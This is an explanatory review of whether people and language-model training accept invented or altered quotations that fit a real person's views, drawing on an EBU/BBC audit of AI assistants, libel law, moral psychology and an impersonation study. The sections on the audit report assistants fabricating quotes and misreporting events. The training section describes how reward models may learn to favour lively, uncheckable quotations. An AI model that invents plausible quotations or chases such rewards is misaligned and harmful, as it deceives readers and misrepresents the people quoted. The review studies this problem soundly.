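# Do language models and human raters accept invented statements that fit a known person?

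## What counts as an invented statement that fits the speaker?

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity use them to answer questions, and many of the answers report what a public figure said or did. Some of these reports are false, and a reader has a fair chance of noticing the ones that are very unlike the person. Other false reports describe the sort of thing the person would say or do. An in-character fabrication is a statement or act that a writer or a machine falsely credits to a real person and that fits what people know of that person's views or manner. Evidence on whether people accept such fabrications, and whether the training of language models rewards them, comes from moral psychology, memory research, audits of AI products and computer science. Researchers in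 these fields use different terms, and a loose term like "false quotation" covers several different things.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, contains two examples. Journalists from 22 public service media organisations put news questions to four AI assistants and checked the answers. One question was why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite trade union, as protesting against "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The EBU and BBC evaluators found that, in the BBC article Perplexity cited, Graham had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

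The sum and the complaint are the same. A negotiator might object that "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation", but few readers would be misinformed about Graham's position, though they would miss her way of putting it. In Unite's *Birmingham council real plans laid bare as it now announces savage cuts*, a press release from the same dispute, Graham again attacks "these savage pay cuts", so she seems to have chosen the adjective and kept using it.

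The other example is an answer Perplexity gave the German broadcaster ZDF, which had asked whether Türkiye is in the EU. Perplexity put a sentence in quotation marks, without naming a speaker, that ended with the claim that EU membership criteria "remain unmet". The sentence comes from a European Parliament press release, *Türkiye's EU accession process must remain frozen*, where it ends with the words "not up for negotiation", referring to the criteria. Perplexity replaced a refusal to give Türkiye easier terms because of its strategic importance with a judgment of how Türkiye has performed.

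Yet the Parliament would probably endorse the verdict. The same press release reports that the Turkish government has failed to address fundamental democratic shortcomings and that the accession process cannot resume. The altered ending therefore misreports the sentence but agrees with the speaker's known position, and a reader who knows that position has no reason to question the ending. The original sentence was itself a press officer's summary of a majority's view, not an individual's speech. It summarized a report that members had adopted by 367 votes to 74, with 188 abstentions.

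### Kinds of false attribution

Both examples are altered quotations, in which the answer changes the wording of a real statement but still presents it as a direct quotation. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that sorts the errors from the audit, separates these from fabricated quotations, which are entirely invented. Perplexity's Birmingham answer also contained two apparent fabrications. It credited the union with a phrase about an "assault on wages and working conditions", and a council spokesperson with a sentence about "measures to support Birmingham City Council employees" affected by the changes. The evaluators could find neither in the cited articles nor anywhere else, and wrote that the quotations "appear to be made up". A failed search cannot prove more than that, since a spokesperson may have said something that no searchable page preserves.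 The council sentence is a good example of an in-character fabrication because it is bland, faintly defensive and believable as the work of a press office.

Whether a checker considers a quotation altered or fabricated depends on how close an original the checker can find. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". But several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the mistake probably began there. If so, journalists condensed his remark, quoting only the word "stupid", and ChatGPT extended the quotation marks to include "trade war".

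A misattribution credits real words to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, and the article that ChatGPT cited named her correctly. This error also fits the supposed speaker, because a president may well agree with his own minister. A search for the exact phrase would find a genuine source, which might reassure a hurried checker.

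An invented statement can describe an act instead of quoting someone. When the BBC asked about bird flu, ChatGPT answered that regions such as Shropshire had brought in zones where keepers must house their poultry. According to the BBC's evaluator, Shropshire had no such housing order on that date. A real act can also be misreported, much as a real quotation can be altered. In an answer about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation following his exoneration. The police had begun the new investigation while the appeal was still under way. Only the timing is wrong, but the error makes the police look as if they had waited for a court to shame them, and the BBC journalist who checked the answer called it materially unfair.

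Satire, historical fiction and role-play also attribute invented words to real people, but they deceive nobody as long as the audience knows the words are invented. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion presents a claim as true, while a performative assertion is one that both sides know does not express the speaker's own view, as when a user asks the model to play a part. On this account, a mock speech written at a user's request is not a lie.

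An openly labelled invention is harmless because writer and reader both know it is invented. It becomes an ordinary falsehood as soon as somebody copies it without the label. Perplexity, for example, cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, in an answer on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and did not mention that the site is satirical.

### Verbatim truth and gist truth

*'It's not literally true, but you get the gist'* (Langdon, Helgason and colleagues) distinguishes verbatim truth, which requires the particular words or details to be correct, from gist truth, which requires only that the general meaning be correct or that people hold it to be. Perplexity's version of Graham's remark is verbatim false but gist true. The Parliament sentence is also verbatim false, and its gist truth depends on what one takes the gist to be, since it is a bad account of what the sentence meant but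 a fair account of what the Parliament thinks.

A person who defends an in-character fabrication is usually thinking of the speaker's general outlook, while a person who objects is thinking of a particular occasion on which the speaker said no such thing. Langdon and colleagues argue that prior knowledge, partisanship and imagination all strengthen belief in a statement's gist, so two readers may agree that a quotation is spurious and still disagree about whether it is true "in spirit". One kind of imagination is prefactual thought, which means imagining how something false now might become true later. Helgason and Effron (2022), in *It Might Become True*, studied how it affects moral judgements of falsehoods.

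A writer who paraphrases commits only to the gist. "Graham said that members could not bear the cuts" is correct if she said anything to that effect. A writer who uses quotation marks also commits to the words themselves. The fullest discussion of this added commitment is in a U.S. Supreme Court libel case, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. Her article quoted him as saying that two senior figures in the field had treated him like an "intellectual gigolo". On the tapes he says that they found him "a private asset but a public liability" and much too junior for important analysts to be seen with, but he does not use the gigolo phrase. Malcolm maintained that some of their conversations had gone unrecorded. For the purposes of its ruling, the Court largely accepted Masson's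 claim that he had not said the disputed things.

A lower court had been willing to protect altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, reasoning that a writer who uses quotation marks tells readers that the words are not an interpretation. It also rejected Masson's proposal to treat any change beyond grammar and syntax as a falsehood, since reporters routinely tidy up speech and many work from notes. The Court held instead that an alteration counts as false in law only if it materially changes what the statement conveys, including "any meaning conveyed by the manner or fact of expression". It found that a jury could reasonably see such a change in five of the six disputed passages. The case then went to trial twice. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a reference page from Middle Tennessee State University,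 the second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness required for libel.

So the Court adopted a gist test, but it defined gist unusually broadly, to include how a person said something and the fact that they said it at all. Saying "savage" is not quite the same as saying "drastic", for example. To illustrate the second point, the Court used John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the remark, it could have damaged Lennon whether or not the band was that popular, because readers would have believed he was the kind of man to say so. The same reasoning applies to in-character fabrications, because someone may hold a view for years and never choose to voice it, and readers of a made-up quotation would believe they had.

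Libel law is a lenient guide to accuracy, however, because it exists to compensate people for injured reputations and can overlook harmless errors. Journalists use the stricter standard in the EBU toolkit, which requires a quotation to contain the exact words in the same order. Perplexity's version of Graham fails that standard, though a court would very likely have accepted it.

The Court also recognized that context affects how literally readers take quotation marks. Readers don't expect the dialogue in a docudrama to be a transcript. Malcolm's article, however, gave no hint that its quotations were reconstructed, and it appeared in a magazine known for careful fact-checking. An AI answer that lists quotations under the heading "Key Quotes", with a link after each one, gives readers similar reasons to take them as the speaker's actual words.

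### Believing, excusing and preferring

A reader believes the council spokesperson's invented sentence if they take it for real. A reader excuses it if they know it is false but judge it acceptable, for example because the council would have said the same thing anyway. A reader prefers it if they compare two answers and choose the one that contains it, for whatever reason.

Studies tend to measure one of these responses, and the result is not evidence about the others. By definition, someone who excuses a falsehood does not believe it. Helgason and Effron studied falsehoods that people can recognise as factually incorrect, and asked participants how unethical it was to tell them. Leniency in such a task cannot show that the same people would have been deceived. Belief does not predict leniency either, since a reader who trusted the quotation may be the angriest on learning that it was invented.

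Preference is the hardest of the three to interpret. The person choosing may not have read the quotation, or may have doubted it but liked the rest of the answer enough to pick it. The choice also depends on the alternative, which is sometimes an abstention, where the model says it does not know. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to acknowledge a lack of knowledge where relevant, and a BBC evaluator in the audit faulted Gemini for failing to say "we don't know". A person who picks an answer with an invented quotation over an abstention may just want an answer. The choice is evidence about the quotation itself only when the competing answer is the same except for an honest paraphrase in the quotation's place.

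### How developers train a language model

Preference matters more because developers build it into the models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so learns grammar, general knowledge and how different people sound. Developers then train it further on good answers that people have written, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them, and the ratings come after this second stage.

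A preference rater is a person, paid or volunteer, who compares answers from models and says which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, explains that developers ask for comparisons because comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, and because people score answers inconsistently. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public collection of such ratings, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, but the comparison alone does not show whether this was because of the correct name, the caveat or the fuller sentence.

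People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to rate answers in their place. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of text. It is trained on many thousands of pairs of answers to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. Because the training predicts raters' choices from the difference between two scores, the comparisons determine only those differences. A high score therefore means that raters would probably choose this answer over others to the same question, whether or not it is true.

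The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so the language model can drift towards answers that score well only because of the reward model's flaws. To limit this, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version of the language model. If raters tend to choose answers with lively quotations and seldom check them, the reward model can learn to score such quotations highly, and this basic procedure has no step for checking whether anyone said the words.

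Some methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In others, a program checks the answer, which works well for sums but is harder to do for what a politician said. Developers also replace some human raters with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Both human raters and model judges may show authority bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it contains a citation or quotation, whether or not that is real. The Supreme Court made a related observation in 1991, that quotations add authority to a statement and credibility to its author.

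## Why do people excuse falsehoods they know to be false?

Psychologists study this question by showing participants a claim, telling them it is false, and asking how wrong it is to make or spread it. A lenient answer should then reflect a moral judgment rather than a mistake about the facts. Most of the claims in this research are statistics, boasts or political assertions. None of the experiments below was designed to test invented quotations, so they apply to in-character fabrications only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

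### Imagining that it could have been true

Soon after Donald Trump took office in 2017, a Time magazine correspondent tweeted that Trump had removed a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. from the Oval Office. Photographs showed that he had not. The claim is close to an in-character fabrication, at least for those of Trump's opponents who could easily imagine him doing it, though it concerned an act rather than a remark.

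Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, used the story of the bust in three experiments that he describes in Behavioral Scientist's *When We Don't Find Lying Immoral*. The 2,783 American participants, who included supporters of both Trump and Hillary Clinton, read political statements and were told explicitly that each was false. Some of the falsehoods suited Trump's supporters, such as his spokespeople's claim that his inauguration had drawn the biggest crowd in history. Others, like the story of the bust, suited Clinton's.

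All the participants rated how unethical it was to tell each falsehood. Half of them first considered a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For the inauguration, they considered whether the crowd would have been bigger in nicer weather, and for the bust, whether Trump would have removed it if he could have got away with it. They judged the falsehoods less harshly than the other participants did, but only when the falsehoods suited their own politics. Nearly everyone still recognised the claims as false.

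One of the two counterfactuals is about the weather, and the other is about Trump's character. A Clinton supporter who agrees that he would have moved the bust if he could is saying that the act would have been typical of him. People defend an invented quotation that fits its speaker in the same way. Effron argues that this kind of defence is attractive because nobody can refute it. Anyone can check whether the bust is still in the room, but not what Trump would have done in other circumstances.

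The prompt softened participants' judgments only of falsehoods that matched their views. If participants had merely been accepting an excuse the prompt suggested, it should have softened their judgments of both sides' falsehoods. In Effron's additional measures, people were also more inclined to accept that a falsehood could have been true when it matched their views.

Imagined conduct can also count against a person. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) reviews several experiments on this. In one, participants read about media pundits who had criticised Barack Obama for saluting marines while holding a coffee cup, and considered whether the same pundits would have criticised Trump for it. Obama's supporters thought they would not, and being prompted to think about it led them to condemn the pundits as hypocrites, although the pundits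 had never had occasion to criticise Trump for such a salute. Trump's supporters did not react this way.

An older experiment in the same review involved a boy who declined to cheat on a test. Observers judged him less moral than the average boy, but only if they thought he knew about a hidden camera. Effron and colleagues suggest that the observers imagined him cheating without the camera and then judged him as if he had done so. These experiments do not measure tolerance of falsehood, because nobody told a lie about the boy or the pundits, but they suggest why someone who already blames a person for imagined behaviour might see a fabricated report of it as a small offence.

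### Imagining that it might become true

In 2022, Helgason and Effron turned from thoughts about the past to thoughts about the future, with six experiments on prefactual thought. *People Are More Willing To Excuse Lies They Think Could One Day* (Spalding, 2022) describes a non-political one. More than 400 students from nearly 60 countries imagined that a friend had listed financial modelling as a skill on his résumé, although he had no experience of it. Half of them then considered that the friend could gain the experience if he took a summer course. The researchers stressed that this was hypothetical and that the friend might never enrol. Even so, the students who considered the course rated the lie as significantly less unethical.

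Other experiments used political falsehoods and gave participants the correct figures. One claim was that white Americans are 300 per cent more likely to get a mortgage than black or Hispanic applicants with the same credentials, when the true figure was 10 per cent. Another was that millions of people had voted illegally in the last presidential election, when the true number was four. Imagining how such a claim might come true made participants less likely to condemn it or the people who spread it. The effect was again greater for claims that fitted participants' politics.

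Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, review the counterfactual and prefactual experiments. Participants who imagined a world in which a falsehood was true judged it less unethical to spread, though they did not become reliably worse at telling fact from fiction. This more lenient judgment weakened their wish to punish the speaker and strengthened their stated intention to like or share the claim on social media. People do not always act on such intentions.

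Imagination seems to make a falsehood more forgivable without making it more believable. The proposed explanation is gist truth, the truth of a claim's broader message. Effron and Helgason give the example of the false claim that guns kill 500 Americans a day, about four times the correct number. Someone who imagines that guns might one day kill that many does not come to believe that they do now. But the broader message, that guns kill many Americans, feels truer, so the wrong number seems a lesser fault.

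The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers chose at random who would imagine the future, so the two groups differed beforehand only by chance, and imagining can explain the later differences. But the researchers measured belief in the gist rather than assigning it. They found that people who rated the gist truer also judged the lie more leniently, a pattern known as mediation. Participants may have reasoned from the gist to the verdict, or some may have decided to forgive the friend first and then called the gist true to justify it. An experimenter would have to change people's belief in the gist directly and see whether their verdicts changed too to distinguish between these possibilities.

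The mortgage and voting examples also show how little factual support a claim needs to have "gist truth" in these experiments. The mortgage claim exaggerates a real disparity thirtyfold. The voting claim has almost no factual basis, yet people on the right could find its gist true because they could imagine future elections full of illegal votes. The researchers record only how true the gist seems to the participant. A reader who calls a made-up quotation "true in spirit" may be right about the speaker or may only be expressing a prejudice.

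Not all leniency depends on gist. Effron and Helgason also review experiments on repetition, in which participants saw fake news headlines that were clearly labeled and that they correctly identified as false. Participants rated a headline as less unethical to publish or share if they had already seen it earlier in the session, apparently because the first encounter provokes a flash of anger and later ones provoke less. This effect was the same whether or not the headline suited the participant's politics. Asking people to base their moral judgments on reason instead of feeling reduced the effect of repetition, but similar encouragement did not significantly reduce the effect of imagination. To reduce the effect of imagination, Effron and Helgason think it more promising to direct people's attention to whether a claim is precisely true.

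### Gist truth and fuzzy-trace theory

Langdon, Helgason, Qiu and Effron generalized from these findings in their 2024 paper on gist truth, arguing that people tolerate and knowingly spread misinformation partly because they put too much faith in its gist. According to *The Spreading of Nuanced Truth*, an IEDP summary for business readers, people tend to think it unethical to convey a gist they consider false, but may find it acceptable to use false evidence to convey a true one. They may also assume that the gist was all the speaker meant to convey, particularly if the speaker is on their side.

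Disputes about gist are also harder to settle than disputes about details, because general claims are harder to refute. A reader can establish that Sharon Graham did not use the word "drastic" in the article that Perplexity cited, but her allies and opponents could argue for a long time about whether the word fairly reflects her views.

The distinction between verbatim and gist comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory which holds that people remember the exact details of a message separately from its underlying meaning, and rely mostly on the meaning when they make decisions. *The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan* (Edelson, Reyna and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to false news. It discusses a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every detail was correct, but the gist was false because the headline implied that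 the vaccine had killed him. An in-character fabrication usually has false details and a true gist, so a fact-checker who examines only the details would accept the headline and reject the fabrication.

Edelson and colleagues argue that knowledge does not always protect people from misinformation. People use their knowledge and experience to judge whether the gist of a claim is plausible, and that judgment probably determines whether they accept and share the claim. By this reasoning, someone who follows a politician closely knows more that could make an invented remark seem plausible. But expertise can also help. Edelson and colleagues cite research in which doctoral students in history tended to notice false premises in questions about their subject instead of just answering the questions.

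George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False May Help Curb the* (2024) summarises work in which David Broniatowski and three co-authors tested the theory on the sharing of misinformation. In two studies of public Facebook data, they found that people are more likely to share misinformation that conveys a simple, clear meaning. In two experiments, a short explanation of why a claim was false deterred sharing better than either the bare statement "This is false" or a detailed list of facts. A notice that somebody never said the words attributed to them is much like the bare statement, since it corrects the wording but doesn't address the gist. Readers who care mainly about the gist might give it little weight, although the experiments did not test corrections of quotations.

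### What the falsehood is for

In the imagination experiments, researchers prompted people to imagine something and observed what changed. Other researchers have studied how people judge falsehoods without such a prompt, and whether their leniency depends on their existing beliefs and loyalties.

Joyner, Buchanan and Yetkili (2023), in *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread on social*, tested beliefs about a single issue instead of party allegiance. In January 2021 they showed 218 Facebook users in England twelve false or misleading posts about the pandemic. They told participants that independent fact-checkers had flagged the posts, then asked how morally acceptable it was for other people to share them. People who trusted the government's handling of the pandemic were more lenient towards posts that flattered the government, and people who distrusted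 it were more lenient towards posts that attacked the government. People who thought the virus posed little risk were more lenient towards posts that played it down. There was no such pattern for posts that exaggerated the danger.

Most people disapproved of sharing the posts, though some were more lenient than others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for every kind of post was below the midpoint of 4, ranging from 2.44 for posts that played down the virus to 3.48 for posts that flattered the government. Joyner and colleagues measured beliefs rather than assigning them, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the result.

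In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher distinguished more carefully than most researchers between excusing a falsehood and believing it. They studied "flagged falsehoods", statements that a non-political authority such as a newspaper has identified as untrue. Participants read an imitation Albuquerque Journal web page about a fictional person named Steve Wooley. The page usually presented him as a state legislator, a Democrat for some readers and a Republican for others. According to the page, Wooley had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers, and had not returned the newspaper's calls.

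Participants then rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, how likely the statement was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it, and how justified he had been in making it. On average they accepted that it was false. But those who suspected that it was true found it far more acceptable, and they tended to share Wooley's politics. So some of the people who seemed to excuse a lie did not accept that it was a lie.

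Galak and Critcher adjusted for both beliefs, and a difference remained. In four studies with a total of 1,839 participants, both sides found the other party's falsehood unjustified and their own party's roughly neutral. When Wooley was presented as a Republican, conservatives rated his falsehood at −0.13 and liberals rated it at −0.94. When he was presented as a Democrat, liberals rated it at −0.22 and conservatives at −0.75.

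Loyalty did not lead people to excuse every falsehood, however. In two further studies, Galak and Critcher compared policy falsehoods, which give a false reason for a party's position, with personal falsehoods, in which a politician invents a detail of his own past. Ben Carson, a 2016 presidential candidate, provides an example of each. He claimed that unemployment rises every time the minimum wage does, and he told stories about teenage knife fights that people who knew him at the time do not remember.

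The experiments covered gun control and affirmative action. Conservatives rated a Republican's policy falsehoods at −0.22 and liberals rated them at −1.45, but the two sides did not differ significantly on personal falsehoods. In a later study, Galak and Critcher found that people were also less forgiving of their own party's falsehoods when these aimed to stop eligible citizens from voting. Such falsehoods might well help a party, but no party openly declares that goal.

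One explanation is trust. In a study with 713 participants, people of both parties agreed that when a politician told a policy falsehood, his own side could trust him more than the other side could. Only his own side treated this as a reason to find the falsehood acceptable. Among participants who did not see him as especially trustworthy to his own party, the partisan gap in how acceptable they found the falsehood disappeared.

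This is hard to explain with a theory that relies on gist alone. A politician who invents a childhood brush with gun violence may sincerely care about gun control, and his supporters presumably know that he does, but they made no special allowance for the invention. One possible explanation is that the gist of a personal story is the experience itself, which never happened. Another is that supporters forgive a falsehood for helping their cause as well as for what it gets right. On either explanation, supporters might be more forgiving of an invented quotation that helps a politician's programme than of an invented anecdote that merely suits the politician's personality.

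The comparison is limited because Wooley lied on his own behalf. When a journalist or a language model invents a remark for a politician, the remark doesn't show the politician's loyalty to anyone. The story of the King bust is a closer match because a third party told it about Trump, and in that case his opponents judged the falsehood less harshly.

### The deeper truth

Supporters sometimes appeal to truth when they excuse a politician's falsehood. *When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) reports online surveys in which American voters gave explicit moral justifications for politicians' statements that plainly had no factual basis. The surveys covered more than 3,900 voters between 2018 and 2023, according to Kim's Civil Beat article *Why Voters Often Defend Political Misinformation* (2024). The voters read a statement by a politician such as Trump or Joe Biden, with a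 notice that an independent fact-checking organisation had found it was not factual. They then said whether the statement was based on objective evidence, whether its overall message was true, and whether it was more important for such a statement to be backed by evidence or to send the right message about American priorities.

MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation* reports averages from the five surveys that included statements by Trump. On a seven-point scale, his supporters rated the statements 3.96 for being based on objective evidence, 1.15 points higher than other voters did. The groups differed much more over what the researchers call moral truth, which supporters rated 5.2 and other voters 2.2. The researchers found a similar gap between Biden's supporters and other voters over his inaccurate suggestion that vaccinated people could not spread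 COVID-19. Voters in both parties applied the stricter, factual standard to politicians they disliked.

A score of 3.96 is close to the middle of the scale, which means that many of Trump's supporters had not fully accepted the fact-checkers' verdict. Civil Beat partly addresses this problem by reporting that even the supporters who recognised his election fraud claims as ungrounded were more likely to consider them important for American priorities. The samples were not nationally representative, and the measures were new. The surveys also presented voters with the idea of a deeper message, and people may adopt such a justification when a questionnaire offers it, even if they had not thought of it before.

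### When people call an inaccurate claim true

The research so far assumes that participants who know the facts will agree on what is false. Psychologists and philosophers at Boston College and Dartmouth tested that assumption in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023). They gave participants a claim along with the correct facts and asked whether they would call the claim true or false.

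In one experiment, 509 Americans read 24 short scenarios. In one scenario, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally. The journalist then reports either 499 or 500, trying either to inform the public accurately or to inflate the politician's popularity. Participants knew the true figure, but the odds that they would call a report true were about 13 times as high when the source was trying to inform as when the source was trying to deceive. The odds were also about 3.6 times as high for the round number, even though it was further from the truth, presumably because readers took it as an approximation.

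In the other experiment, 672 Democrats and Republicans judged slanted news reports of scientific findings. The more participants thought an outlet meant to mislead, the more likely they were to call its report false, though this is only a correlation. The effect of round numbers is also uncertain, since it did not appear in three preliminary studies, but Handley-Miner and colleagues repeatedly found the effect of stated intentions. They suggest that people use the words "true" and "false" partly to tell others whether a source is reliable.

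A person who calls the report of 500 true is not excusing a falsehood, because they don't see one. People may judge altered quotations the same way. A reader who thinks that a reporter or an AI assistant was honestly trying to convey Graham's complaint might call "drastic pay reductions" an accurate quotation, then change their mind on learning that the writer wanted to make her sound milder. Wholly invented quotations are different. Handley-Miner and colleagues chose claims that were neither exact nor badly wrong, and they do not expect intentions to matter for a claim that departs drastically from the facts.

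They also suggest that if the people who give feedback to language model developers have a loose idea of what counts as true, training may pass that idea on to the models. This possibility is a reason to examine those raters, but the experiments provide no direct evidence about them because they did not involve preference raters or model answers.

### From factual claims to quotations

The research described here includes no experiment on whether people excuse an invented quotation more readily when it fits the speaker. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Participants would read a quotation that either fitted the speaker or did not, learn that the speaker never said it, and judge how wrong it was to publish it. The closest research on quotations concerns belief, such as the work on AI-written answers attributed to politicians described in PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate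 answers more authentic than real political speech*.

There is reason to expect people to excuse an invented statement that is in character, because they can always say "She would have said it," and no one can disprove that. People are also used to loose quotation in everyday speech. Someone who repeats a friend's sarcastic remark about the weather will often keep the tone and the point but change the words.

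But the results may not carry over to invented quotations. The false statistics in these experiments are mostly about the world in general, while a made-up quotation misrepresents a particular person, who may object even if the sentiment is right. Many of the statistics also exaggerate something real, such as a gap in mortgage approvals, while an invented quotation may not be based on any real occasion. Readers also expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, and may resent a made-up quotation more than an inflated number. The most similar experiments, on the King bust and on autobiographical inventions like Carson's, support different conclusions.

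### Evidence that people favour truth

This does not mean that people are indifferent to whether a statement is true. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports four experiments by Nicolas Fay of the University of Western Australia and his colleagues, with 4,607 participants in total. In two of the experiments, people wrote short messages, either to persuade others of a claim or to attract as much attention as possible. The researchers randomly assigned writers to use information they believed to be true, to use information they believed to be false, or to choose freely. In the other two, GPT-3.5, an early model from OpenAI, wrote the messages under the same instructions. A separate group of people then rated the messages.

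Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive and more interesting, and said they would be more likely to share them. False messages often made readers believe the claim less than before. The writers also tended to be truthful. When they were free to persuade however they liked, readers rated their messages almost as truthful as those from writers told to be accurate. Writers were a little less careful about the truth when they aimed to get attention, but this did not make readers more engaged or more willing to share.

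However, truth mattered less to sharing than whether a message evoked positive emotions and gave readers something to talk about with others. Fay and his colleagues also studied mainly Western, educated participants in a controlled setting, and they did not examine repetition or source credibility.

These findings and the research on leniency can both be right. A person may generally prefer true messages and still forgive a particular lie, and Fay and his colleagues did not ask anyone to forgive one. Their false messages were also easier for true messages to beat than a fabrication that fits a known person would be. Writers based them on information they disbelieved, and many readers evidently rejected the overall message as well as the details. When a fabrication fits a known person, readers already accept its gist.

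Studies also suggest that people share false stories more often by mistake than knowingly. In *Why do people spread false information online?*, the strongest predictors of whether people would share a false story were believing it was true and thinking they had seen it before. IEDP cites a survey in which 21 per cent of active Facebook users agreed that they had shared a political news story they thought at the time was made up. Others may have done so without admitting it, and some who admitted it may have shared the story to mock it.

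## Do people believe invented words more readily when they suit the speaker?

People can excuse an invented quotation only if they know it is invented, and usually nobody has told them. They see words with a name attached and either believe or doubt that the person said them. A researcher could test whether fit affects belief by showing people the same words under different names. A large British experiment with answers written by a language model included a comparison of this kind. Memory researchers have spent longer on a related question, which is whom people name when they remember a statement but not who made it.

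### Imitating the guests on Question Time

Question Time is a BBC television programme on which politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues collected 520 answers that 112 panellists gave on the programme in 2020 and 2021. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer each question as the same panellist would, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. The prompt contained the question and the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article but not the real answer, so each imitation was an invented answer meant to fit the panellist.

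In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers. The researchers did not mention the model until the end, so participants believed that every answer came from the programme. Some participants saw a question, the speaker's name and a single answer, real or imitated, and said how far they agreed that it was authentic, coherent and relevant. Others compared the real answer and the imitation side by side. The rest saw one answer with a short biography of the speaker and rated whether it came from that person. Some of this last group saw a real answer under the name and biography of another panellist, chosen at random.

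Herbold and colleagues reported the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average ratings by a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison of authenticity ratings | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Imitation above real answer, with the speaker's name only | 0.66 |
| Imitation above real answer, side by side | 0.22 |
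| Imitation above real answer, with the speaker's biography | 0.28 |
| Real answer under its true speaker above real answer under a random speaker | 0.46 |
| Imitation under the imitated speaker above real answer under a random speaker | 0.71 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.66 would mean that a randomly chosen imitation outscored a randomly chosen real answer about 68 per cent of the time, and a d of 0.28 would mean about 58 per cent. The peer-reviewed version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure of effect size on the same data and reaches the same conclusions.

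The comparison with random speakers shows the effect of fit. When only the name and biography changed, participants were less willing to accept that the person had said the same words, so they were not simply accepting anything that looked like a transcript. They also rated invented words under a suitable name well above real words under an unsuitable one.

However, this is a fairly crude test of fit. Half the panellists were politicians, and the others included business people, journalists, medical experts and writers. A random swap could give a minister's defence of the government to an opponent, or a doctor's answer to a novelist, and a participant could reject such a pairing from the biography alone. The result shows that people notice when words belong to the wrong sort of person, but not that they can tell a typical remark from an untypical one by the same person. The researchers also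 swapped only real answers, so the effect of fit on invented answers is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because participants thought all the answers were real.

The largest advantage for the imitations, 0.66, may overstate how much more people believed them. It came from participants who saw only a name and rated the statement "The response to the question is authentic". They also rated similar statements about coherence and relevance, on which the imitations led by much more (1.25 and 1.23). Some may have taken "authentic" to mean something like "a good, sincere answer". Participants who saw a biography rated a plainer statement, that the response "came from the speaker described above", and the imitations led by 0.28. The biographies may have caused some of the drop, but the smaller number is probably the better measure of belief.

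#### Different words and different views

The participants who saw both answers also judged whether the two were similar in content. They considered about half the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. Similarity had almost no connection with authenticity (a correlation of −0.16). If anything, participants found an imitation slightly more authentic when it differed from what the panellist had said. This may be because they were judging from a general idea of the speaker, since few viewers remember a particular answer from an old episode.

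An imitation can differ in content from the panellist's real answer and still be in character. For the 2026 paper, Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs themselves. In 21, the arguments differed but the conclusions did not conflict. In 16, one answer did not address the question, and that answer was the real panellist's in 14 cases and the model's in two. In the remaining 13, both answers addressed the question but gave different positions. If that proportion holds for all the dissimilar pairs, about 13 per cent of the imitations gave the panellist a position different from the one they took on the programme.

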